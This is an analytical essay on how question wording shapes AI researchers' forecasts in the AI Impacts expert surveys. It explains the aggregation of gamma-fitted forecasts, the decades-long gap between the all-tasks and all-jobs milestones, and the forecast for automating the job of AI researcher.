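# How question wording changes survey forecasts of automated AI research

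## The surveys and how they turn answers into a date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of people who publish research on artificial intelligence (AI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate, among other things, when machines will be able to do the work that people now do. Accounts of the survey usually reduce those estimates to single years, which depend heavily on how AI Impacts words the question.

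In the 2024 round, some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (the all-tasks milestone). Others estimated when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers (the all-jobs milestone). According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that covered the results in October 2026, the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2042 for all tasks and in 2098 for all jobs. The two dates are 56 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because jobs consist of tasks.

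Forecasts of automated AI research have the same difficulty, because AI Impacts includes "AI researcher" among the occupations whose automation respondents date just before they date the automation of all jobs. ESPAI therefore offers several dates for when researchers expect AI to do AI research, and choosing a different one can change the forecast more than anything that has happened in AI between two rounds of the survey.

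### Who answers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which are mostly conferences. For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, the two best known in machine learning. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled.

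| Round | When people answered | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 |

A wider pool could have moved the date by itself. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and found that authors from the four new venues held opinions similar to those of authors from the original two. The questions also stayed almost the same from round to round, so the drop of about 13 years between 2022 and 2023 looks like a real change of opinion.

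The 2024 figures need more care. AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, so the newest ESPAI date reflects what researchers thought 21 months earlier. Portfolio reports that the team e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and then removed 23% of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts had earlier listed the exclusion of about 20% of completed surveys as a weakness of a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, though the reason for AI Impacts' own exclusions is at least clear. The team also thinks that researchers at the companies building the most capable models are probably underrepresented. On its website, AI Impacts calls the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That cannot be right, because its own previous round had 2,778 respondents.

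Only 10% to 21% of invited researchers respond, which would bias the dates if responding were correlated with their views about AI. Katja Grace describes the precautions against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025). The team writes to every author whose address it can find instead of letting the survey spread by word of mouth. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents receive about $50, and those who do not answer receive several reminders. ESPAI's response rate is ordinary or better for this kind of survey. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of around 10% for an invitation list of this size, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% with similar recruiting.

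For the 2023 round, the team looked up demographic details of many people who had not answered. Women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at about 84%. The lower response from people who studied in Asia affects the dates because this group expects the all-tasks milestone sooner. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance within 30 years among respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees, compared with 74 years among those with North American ones. If everybody had answered, the published date would probably have been earlier, but not by much, because the Asian group's response rate was only about a sixth below the overall rate.

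The sampling supports the claim that the dates fairly represent what people who publish at these venues would answer when asked in this way, but it doesn't show that they are good forecasters. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

### Different people date different milestones

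To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each respondent only some of the questions, and most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 gave forecasts for the all-tasks milestone and 774 for the all-jobs milestone. Each respondent also gave forecasts for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

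Few people refused to answer, so refusals don't explain the small numbers. AI Impacts reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question about the number of years until the occupation of AI researcher becomes automatable. Perhaps some researchers found their own job the hardest to put a date on, but the response rate alone isn't enough to show that.

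Random assignment helps isolate the effect of wording. Because chance alone decides who gets which question, the people asked about all tasks and the people asked about all jobs should hold much the same views about AI. A gap of decades between groups of hundreds therefore has to come from the questions they read. However, the "surveyed researcher" who gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all jobs is a composite of two groups, and quite possibly few individuals would accept both dates. Someone asked for both on one page might notice the tension and change one of them.

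Before the 774 people in the 2023 all-jobs group estimated when all jobs would become automatable, they did the same for four named occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also gave a date for an existing occupation of their choice that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The dates for AI researchers and for all jobs therefore come from the same people in the same sitting, while the date for all tasks comes from different people.

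### From three answers to one year

In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name the years, while the other half receive the years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and name the probabilities. Either way, the answers are three points on a curve of how likely that person thinks it is that machines will have reached the milestone by any given time.

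Three points are not yet a curve, and the points of different people lie at different years. So the analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the chance that the wait ends around time *t* is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Adding up the chances from today to year *t* gives the cumulative curve *F*(*t*), the probability that the milestone has arrived by then.

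When *k* is 1, the gamma distribution is the exponential distribution, and the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived. The answers "10% in 3 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 66 years" fit this curve almost exactly. The answers "10% in 15 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 26 years" require a *k* of about 22, which puts nearly all of the probability around year 20. Both respondents give the same 50% year, but the second is much more confident about it, and the method preserves this difference.

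A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, *k* and *θ*, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Every gamma curve also climbs towards 100% in the long run, so it cannot represent a person who thinks that the milestone may never come.

The next step is an average, taken over the curves and not over the years. For each future year the analysts take every respondent's fitted probability and compute the mean:

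*F̄*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)] / *n*

The group's 50% year is the year in which this average passes one half. This is the figure that ends up in the headlines.

A small example shows how different this is from averaging dates. Suppose only two people answer, and both have exponential curves, one reaching 50% in 10 years and the other in 100 years. An exponential curve that reaches 50% at *m* years has the formula *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), which gives the following probabilities.

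| Years from now | First respondent (*m* = 10) | Second respondent (*m* = 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 12.9% | 44.0% |
| 26 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 29.3% | 63.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The joint 50% year is 26 years away, whereas the plain average of 10 and 100 is 55. The first respondent is fairly sure the milestone will have arrived by year 26, and the second gives that about one chance in six. These two probabilities average to 50%, although neither respondent puts the chance at 50% for that year.

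Extreme answers affect the joint forecast less than they affect a simple average of the dates. If the second respondent's answer changes from 100 years to 1,000, the average rises from 55 years to 505, but the joint 50% point only moves from 26 years to 49. Different respondents also determine the early and late ends of the joint curve. With the original answers, the curve reaches 10% after about 3 years, mostly because of the first respondent, and 90% after about 232 years, entirely because of the second. The published 2023 forecast for all tasks, which reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% only in 2047, presumably also combines early and late answers from different people, so its spread should not be read as the beliefs of a typical researcher.

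The joint curve in the example flattens over time. One extra percentage point of probability corresponds to a little over a year near year 26, but almost three years near year 50. For milestones that people place far in the future, a modest disagreement about probabilities can therefore produce a large disagreement about dates, and a gap of many decades between two questions may make the underlying difference in belief look larger than it is.

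Far-off dates also depend more on the fitted curve. Suppose the second respondent was asked about fixed years. The answers would have been about 7% for 10 years ahead, 13% for 20 and 29% for 50. The "100 years" would come from extending the gamma curve twice as far ahead as the last question. When ESPAI reports a date late in this century or in the next, that date depends partly on this kind of extrapolation.

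Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the same two operations, fitting a curve to each response and then combining the curves, and stresses that both require judgement. Using a different family of curves, or taking their median instead of their mean, would also be defensible and could give a different year from the same answers. The published figures for the 2022 round also differ by one year, which is not a meaningful difference here. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the all-tasks date at 2059, from what it called a "complicated aggregate forecast", and the later journal paper gives 2060.

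The published charts show a shaded band around the average curve, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. For the 2016 survey, the team made the band by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from the sample and recalculated the average, and repeated this 10,000 times. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people answered. Grace and colleagues warn that this does not mean researchers had come to agree. Individual answers remained very far apart.

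### Framing effects and definition differences

The same calculation produces the dates for all tasks and for all jobs, so the difference between them must come from the questions. A question can change an answer in two separate ways.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same thing differently. Grace and colleagues take the idea from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who showed that people choose differently between the same options when only the description changes. For example, a shopper may prefer minced beef labelled "80% lean" to the same beef labelled "20% fat".

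A definition difference is a change in answers that arises because two questions describe different things. If you ask a builder when a family can move into a new house, and then when the whole job will be finished, including the garden wall, the second date should be later. The builder's answers are consistent, and the gap between them is useful because it shows how long the wall will take.

The meaning of a gap between two survey dates depends on whether the questions describe the same event. If they do, and the answers are decades apart, then at least one of the dates, and perhaps both, doesn't reflect what the respondents believe. The gap shows how unsteady their opinions are and gives no information about AI, so averaging the two dates is reasonable. If the questions describe two different events, both dates may be sound, and the gap is a forecast of how long the remaining work will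 take after the first event. Averaging the dates would then give a date that corresponds to neither event.

A survey can ask for the year by which a milestone reaches a fixed probability, or for the probability that it happens by a fixed year. Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically equivalent but find that respondents answer them differently. They see no clear evidence on which is more accurate, and average over the two in AI Impacts' calculations. But they keep separate dates for all tasks and all jobs, and most people quote the all-tasks date. In 2022 AI Impacts admitted to some unease about that, writing that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about all jobs, a question it considered conceptually similar.

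Both the all-tasks and the all-jobs questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents are supposed to date the moment when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the all-jobs milestone as requiring economic deployment in addition to capability. That would make the gap between the answers an ordinary difference in definition, because businesses can take decades to adopt a machine that already works, but it contradicts the question's wording. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and they would call it a framing effect only insofar as the two questions refer to the same event.

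## All tasks or all jobs

AI Impacts wrote the all-tasks and all-jobs questions as two ways of getting the same answer. In the notes to the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues list three ways to find out when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence: asking directly, asking when machines could do all human occupations, and asking how far AI has come and extrapolating. They call the occupations question "logically similar" to the direct one, with more emphasis on employment. But in all four rounds, respondents expected all jobs to be automated decades later than all tasks.

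### The two wordings

The all-tasks group reads one short definition, in which unaided machines are better and cheaper than human workers at every task. Respondents are asked to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

The all-jobs group reads its definition in two steps. Respondents first learn when a single occupation counts as fully automatable, with the same comparison to human workers and the same exception for cases such as jury membership, and they apply this to several specific occupations. They then read about full automation of labor, which requires that machines "could be built" to pass the test in every occupation.

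Both groups also see the reminder to think about feasibility, not adoption. The wordings differ in more than the choice of "task" or "occupation".

| | All-tasks question | All-jobs question |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the milestone | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| Machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Condition on the machines | They "can accomplish" the work | They "could be built" to do it |
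| Assumption of undisturbed science | Yes | No |
| Run of job questions beforehand | No | Four named occupations, then one that the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Dates in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 years ahead | 10, 20 and 50 years ahead |

Two of these differences are unlikely to explain why the all-jobs date is so late. It may be possible to build a machine before a working one exists, so the wording "could be built" should make the all-jobs date earlier, if it has any effect. The 40 years in the all-tasks question began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues retained it to keep the rounds comparable. It affects only the respondents who receive fixed years, and for them it moves only the last of three points on the curve.

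### The dates in four rounds

| Round | All tasks, 10% | All jobs, 10% | Gap | All tasks, 50% | All jobs, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for the first three rounds come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, whose article gives only the 50% years.

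Some of these numbers differ by one or two years elsewhere, which is small compared with gaps of 56 to 104 years. For the 2016 survey, the journal paper gives 2138 in a table and 2136 in its text. The original report on that survey gives 122 years in the body and 120 in the abstract, so 2136 probably comes from the rounded figure. Grace and colleagues explain in the 2024 preprint of the journal paper that the published all-tasks dates for 2022 differ by one year because of small changes to the code and data cleaning.

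The gap between the two forecasts depends heavily on the probability chosen. In 2023, they were 10 years apart at 10% probability (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at 50% (2047 and 2116). People usually quote the 50% year, but the 10% year is more relevant to someone concerned about early arrival.

The waiting times make the pattern easier to understand. They run from the year of each survey.

| Round | Wait to 10%: tasks, jobs | Ratio | Wait to 50%: tasks, jobs | Ratio |
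|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 and 20 years | 2.2 | 45 and 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 7 and 28 years | 4.0 | 37 and 142 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 4 and 14 years | 3.5 | 24 and 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | – | – | 18 and 74 years | 4.1 |

(The 37 years for 2022 are the figure that Grace and colleagues give. Subtracting 2022 from 2060 gives 38, which hardly changes the ratio.)

Since 2022, respondents have put all jobs about four times as far away as all tasks. The ratios are similar at 10% and 50% probability, though those at 10% are rough because the short waits are rounded to whole years. Multiplying the 2023 waits for all tasks by 3.75 gives 15 years at 10% and 90 years at 50%, close to the 14 and 93 years the survey found for all jobs. The all-jobs forecast therefore looks much like the all-tasks forecast with every wait multiplied by the same number.

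The gap at 50% fell from 104 years to 69 and then to 56 because both waits shrank in roughly the same proportion, so the narrowing isn't evidence that researchers are gradually reconciling their views of tasks and jobs. In relative terms, the answers to the two questions are as far apart as they were in 2022, and further apart than in 2016.

The stretch also suggests that researchers don't expect a roughly fixed delay. If they believed that machines would master all jobs, say, 50 years after mastering all tasks, the gap would be 50 years at 10% probability as well as at 50%. They could still expect a delay of very uncertain length.

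The gap in years is only partly due to the flat part of the curve, where small differences in probability become large differences in years. The forecasts also differ widely for the same year. In 2047, the all-tasks forecast is 50%, while a straight line between the published all-jobs figures gives about 15%. The true all-jobs figure may be somewhat higher, because such curves usually rise faster at first, but that still leaves a difference of around 30 percentage points.

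Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the all-jobs date was more than 50 years later than the all-tasks date in four separate surveys. The all-jobs date is much less precise, though. It comes from 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 259 and 461 for all tasks. Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who received fixed probabilities, using averages that exclude the most extreme answers. The all-tasks wait fell by about 12 years, with a confidence interval of 8 to 17, and the all-jobs wait fell by about 38 years, with an interval of 13 to 62. The 48-year drop in the headline all-jobs date is therefore a rough estimate.

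The gap also appears within regions. In the 2016 results that Grace and colleagues report, respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees forecast a wait of 30 years for the automation of all tasks and 104 years for all jobs. Those with North American degrees forecast 74 and 169 years. The survey report highlighted the 44-year difference between the two groups on all tasks as striking, but the difference between the two questions was larger within each group, at 74 years for the Asian group and 95 for the North American one.

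### Why no job should outlast the last task

The gap is in the wrong direction. Suppose a job is a set of tasks, and machines can do the job once they can do every task in it. If a baker's job consists of kneading, baking and selling, and machines can knead by 2030, bake by 2035 and sell by 2040, then they can do the baker's job by 2040.

In general, write *d*(*k*) for the date at which machines can do task *k*. Then

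date for a job = the latest *d*(*k*) among the tasks in that job

date for all jobs = the latest *d*(*k*) among the tasks that occur in any job

date for all tasks = the latest *d*(*k*) among all tasks

Every task that occurs in a job is also one of "all tasks". The latest date in a larger collection cannot be earlier than the latest date in a part of it, so

date for all jobs ≤ date for all tasks

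All tasks and all jobs are automated on the same date if the last task to be automated is part of somebody's job. If nobody does that task for a living, all jobs are automated first.

If machines can do all tasks by year *t*, they can also do all jobs by then. A consistent respondent must therefore give all jobs at least as high a probability as all tasks in every year. The same is then true of the average of the respondents' probability curves, and random assignment makes the group asked about jobs comparable to the group asked about tasks. Consistent respondents would therefore produce an all-jobs date no later than the all-tasks date, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later.

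The argument assumes that a job is nothing more than its tasks. This is open to doubt, because somebody also has to decide which tasks are worth doing, fit them together, notice when the plan has stopped making sense, and take responsibility for the result. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that AI researchers "must manage ambiguous goals" and that the available evidence on automating their work leaves this out. Machines could also do each step of a job more cheaply than a person but cost more for the whole job, if handing the work from one machine to the next is expensive.

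A defender of the premise can reply that workers also do the choosing, coordinating and handing over. If these count as tasks, then "every task" covers them, and machines that cannot yet manage ambiguous goals have not reached the all-tasks milestone. Responsibility is a harder case, because people may want a human to be accountable however good the machine is. But this is close to the jury example, and both questions exclude advantages of this kind.

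I think this reply works for the definitions, but it doesn't settle what respondents had in mind. "Task" can easily suggest a small piece of work with a clear beginning and end, while "occupation" suggests a person with twenty years of experience. If respondents read the words this way, the group asked about all tasks gave dates for a smaller achievement than the one defined in their question.

If that reading is right, forecasts for ordinary jobs should also be late, since all jobs involve some judgement and coordination. The 2016 results don't fit this well. Respondents expected machines to match truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, all before the all-tasks date of 2061, so asking about an occupation does not always produce a date in the next century. If respondents see something extra in jobs, it must delay their forecasts much more for some occupations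 than for others. AI researcher, which respondents date later than all tasks, may be one of the occupations with a longer delay.

The 2023 results contain a stranger inconsistency among the task forecasts. One of the 39 narrow tasks was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, three years later than the 24-year forecast for every task. The comparison isn't strict, because different people answered the two questions and solving a problem that has defeated every human is arguably not a task that human workers do. Still, the date for every task should be clearly later than the dates for most individual tasks, and the forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems was already 22 years. This suggests that the gap arises partly because the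 all-tasks date is too early, not only because the all-jobs date is too late.

### What might cause the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Portfolio reports the same position for the 2024 round, adding that differences in definition and in how the questions were asked may contribute. The preprint is slightly inconsistent in what it calls this. Its text refers ahead to a section on the "framing effect" of the two questions, but that section's title uses the more neutral word "differences".

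The journal paper mentions two possible explanations, the missing instruction about science and the series of job questions. The preprint adds two possible misreadings, based on the team's experience of testing questions. Respondents might think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they might estimate when machines would be adopted, despite being instructed otherwise. These explanations imply different results, so the published numbers allow some rough tests.

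**The missing instruction.** The all-tasks group was told to assume that no wars, collapses or bans would hold up research. The all-jobs group was not, which would make its date later. In 2023, the all-jobs forecast was 10% by 2037. The all-tasks forecast rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, which puts it near 30% by 2037 if the line between the two is straight. For disruption alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to expect it to block two out of every three arrivals that would otherwise happen by 2037, a very bleak view of the next 14 years. The questions on truck drivers and retail salespeople also lacked the instruction, yet their dates are early, although disruption has less time to affect an early date. The missing instruction probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

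**"Never" answers.** Some respondents think that certain jobs will never be automatable, and the 2023 analysis kept their answers as an extremely long wait. Suppose that this was the only difference between the groups, so that a share *p* of the all-jobs group answered "never" and the rest thought exactly like the all-tasks group. The joint forecasts would then satisfy

*F*(all jobs) = (1 − *p*) · *F*(all tasks)

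Because the all-jobs forecast reaches 50%, *p*, the share of people who say "never", cannot be more than one half. If those answers were the only difference between the two forecasts, the all-jobs forecast would be at least half as high as the all-tasks forecast in every year. For 2037 it was about a third as high, 10% compared with roughly 30%. So people who say "never" can explain part of why the all-jobs forecast reaches 50% so late, but not why it also reaches 10% later. The 10% year depends most on the respondents with the shortest forecasts, so they must also have given later dates for jobs.

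Physical work does not seem to be the main reason that respondents expected all jobs to be automated later than all tasks. It could explain the gap if the all-tasks group had only desk work in mind, but respondents in 2023 didn't think physical tasks were so far off. They gave a machine a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks. The all-jobs respondents also named the occupations they expected to be automated last, which Grace and colleagues sorted into standard categories. The largest were computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare involves a good deal of physical skill, but if physical work were the main obstacle, building, repair or farming would probably be in the top five.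 However, the wiring question did not require the machine to be cheaper than an electrician, and cost could delay physical automation for a long time after a demonstration.

**Adoption.** Some respondents probably overlooked the word "feasibility" and gave the year when they expected machines to have actually taken over all jobs, which would be later than the year when machines could do so. But this doesn't fit the early dates for particular jobs well. A respondent in 2016 who was thinking of the actual replacement of all truck drivers would have had to expect it within about 11 years. The explanation would work better if respondents thought about feasibility for single jobs but adoption for the whole economy. This is possible, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a state of society, but no published figure tests it.

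Just before respondents in the all-jobs group estimate when all jobs will be automated, they name a job that they think will be automated later than almost all others and estimate a date for it. The full set of jobs cannot be automated before that one, so the first date acts as a lower limit on the second. The all-tasks group never has to look for the hardest task.

Such a search could lower a forecast considerably. If ten difficult jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A respondent who thinks of one typical hard job might answer 90% for all ten, whereas one who goes through the list would give a much lower figure. In reality the outcomes are not independent, because a breakthrough that automates one job would help automate others, so the true figure would lie between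 35% and 90%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect in 1994 under the name of support theory. In their account, people judge the probability of a description, and the judgement depends on how much evidence, or support, the description brings to mind. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one possibility and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

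Spelling out the cases within a description tends to increase its support, even when the description already included them implicitly. For the all-jobs question, *A* is "machines can do all jobs by 2060" and *B* is "at least one job is still out of reach". If the support is 3 for *A* and 2 for *B*, the probability of *A* is 3/5, or 60%. Suppose the respondent then spends a few minutes thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and the job they consider hardest, any of which could be the job still out of reach. If the support for *B* rises to 6, the probability of *A* falls to 3/9, or 33%, and the year in which it reaches 50% moves later. The theory therefore predicts the observed gap from the order of the questions.

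Based on the wording alone, the theory predicts a later date for "every task" than for "all occupations". Tasks are smaller units than jobs. Surgery, for example, contains many separate tasks, and machines could fail at any of them, so "every task" should bring more obstacles to mind. The surveys found an earlier date for "every task". The theory can accommodate this result, because the phrase doesn't name any tasks and respondents may never start to list them. But then the result is explained by the list of jobs given beforehand rather than by the difference between tasks and jobs.

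Some further evidence supports the explanation based on the sequence of questions. If respondents base their all-jobs date on the occupation they expect to be automated last, the two dates should move together. The same test that found a fall of about 38 years in the wait for all jobs between 2022 and 2023 also found a fall of about 32 years for the last occupation, which respondents chose themselves. Both estimates are very uncertain, and dates for similar events would tend to move together anyway, so this result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

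The label "high-level machine intelligence" may also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues meant it to capture the familiar ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI". AI researchers hear a lot of talk about when those will arrive, and many may have a date in mind before they reach the words "every task". They are less likely to have one for the full automation of labor. This would explain how respondents can give an earlier date for "every task" than for a single mathematics problem. It also fits the other forecasts in the journal paper. The all-tasks date of 2047 is close to the median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, while the all-jobs date is later than every other judgement-based forecast that Grace and colleagues list. But this is my conjecture from the pattern of answers, and people could also agree on a date because they have good reasons for it.

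The series of job questions seems to me the most likely main cause, with the missing instruction, the "never" answers and some confusion about adoption contributing. AI Impacts could help settle this fairly cheaply by asking some respondents the all-jobs question without the job questions before it, and having some all-tasks respondents first name and date the hardest task. If looking for the hardest case affects the forecasts, the first change should make the all-jobs date earlier and the second should make the all-tasks date later.

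Until then, the 69 years should not be treated as a forecast of the time between machines being able to do every task and being able to do every job. Under the definitions, machines that can do every task can already do every job. It is less clear which date is the better forecast. The all-jobs group thought harder about obstacles before answering, which is a reason to trust its date more, but concentrating on obstacles can also make people too pessimistic.

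### The estimate from past progress

The third route avoids both milestones. Respondents named the area of AI in which they had worked longest, and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how much of the distance between the state of the area when they started and human-level performance the field had covered since. If progress continues at the same speed,

total time from start to human level = years worked / fraction of the distance covered

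A researcher who has spent five years on speech recognition and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance in that time would get a total of 25 years, with 20 remaining.

In 2023 the median result was 19 years. Grace and colleagues compare this with 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all jobs, and call it "not vastly different" from the figure for all tasks. They also consider it an overestimate because it is based on a constant rate of progress. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half. The result may also be too high because the paper's formula gives the total time from the start of the respondent's work. If the 19 years are that total, the remaining wait is shorter by the years already worked, typically about five.

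This seems to support the all-tasks date, but only weakly, because both milestones depend on the slowest area, not the median one. Half of all areas could reach human level within 19 years while the last one takes a century. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are also methods, and machines might master every task without those methods ever reaching human level. Grace and colleagues do argue that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole. If they are right, the 93-year forecast for all jobs is the outlier. The extrapolation has the advantage of relying on what respondents have seen rather than on how they imagine a distant milestone, although "human level" in an area is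 as vague as anything in the other two questions.

### How the wording gets lost in citation

People who quote these dates rarely reproduce the questions, so they may supply their own explanation for the gap between the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the American research organisation RAND in April 2026, gives at least two explanations. One is a deployment requirement, which the review's summary adds to the all-jobs milestone even though the survey told respondents to consider only feasibility.

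A chapter on methods treats the same 69 years as a framing effect, which is closer to what Grace and colleagues suggest. But it replaces the all-tasks wording with a definition from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues started from that definition in 2016 and deliberately made it more demanding, changing "most professions" to "every task" and "as well as a typical human" to better and more cheaply than human workers. With the older wording, a long gap would not be surprising, since the last profession could easily be automated decades after most of the others. The RAND summary has the correct definition, so the document contains two incompatible versions of the all-tasks milestone.

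Language models drafted most of the review's text. According to the review, its human authors checked every citation and repeatedly had to correct drafts that conflated distinct concepts. They may have missed one such error here, but people also make this mistake unaided, and the preprint suggests that some of its own respondents may have done so.

The error could mislead readers who use the dates for planning. The review recommends separating when a capability first exists from when businesses deploy it, citing the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. A policymaker who follows this advice would naturally take 2047 as the capability date and 2116 as the deployment date, and conclude that AI researchers expect society to have about 70 years to adjust. But the all-jobs respondents were not forecasting deployment,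 because they were told to leave adoption out.

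## The job of AI researcher and the tasks of AI research

The all-jobs group first forecasts when machines will be able to do particular occupations, including the respondents' own, AI researcher. This is the survey's most direct forecast of automated AI research. The group expects machines to be able to do that job later than the all-tasks group expects them to be able to do every task. In 2023 AI Impacts also began asking about individual research tasks, such as repeating a published experiment, and respondents expected machines to be able to do these much sooner than the whole job.

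### What respondents read

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) laid out the job question as a grid. After the definition, respondents estimated how many years would pass before "the following present-day occupations will be fully automatable". The grid had a row for each of the four occupations, with AI researcher last, and a column for each of the three probabilities.

The row for the respondents' own job contained only the words "AI researcher". Grace and colleagues fully describe each of the 39 narrow tasks in an appendix to the journal paper, but they only name the four jobs. A respondent could therefore think of a doctoral student running experiments, a professor who mostly supervises and applies for grants, or an engineer at a company. "Better than human workers" could also mean either better than the typical researcher or better than the best ones.

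The word "present-day" removes one ambiguity. Respondents should estimate when the job as people do it now will be automated, not whatever AI researchers may be doing in 2050 with AI systems to help them.

### When the job becomes automatable

The papers on the survey report the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher less clearly than the dates for all tasks and all jobs. For 2016, Grace and colleagues reported the forecast number of years until each job is automated, broken down by the region where respondents earned their first degree.

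| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All jobs | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

For AI researchers, these waits give 2096 (Europe), 2125 (Asia) and 2140 (North America). The date for the three groups combined must fall between 2096 and 2140, because an average of several curves cannot cross one half before the earliest curve does or after the latest.

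The answers from respondents who studied in Asia are odd. They gave the shortest waits in all the other rows of the table, but they expected automating AI researchers to take longer than the Europeans did. They also expected AI researchers to be automated about five years after all jobs were, even though "all jobs" includes AI researchers.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues plot the AI-researcher date on a chart but do not print the number. In the chart's date order, the job is second to last, after all tasks (2047), a long-unsolved problem in mathematics (2050) and surgeon, and before all jobs (2116). *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, describes the results as implying "two human generations" in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people while some other jobs remain out of reach. Counting back two generations of 25 to 30 years from 2116 would put the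 50% year for AI researchers at around 2056 to 2066. This estimate rests on a loose reading of a chart and is not a survey result.

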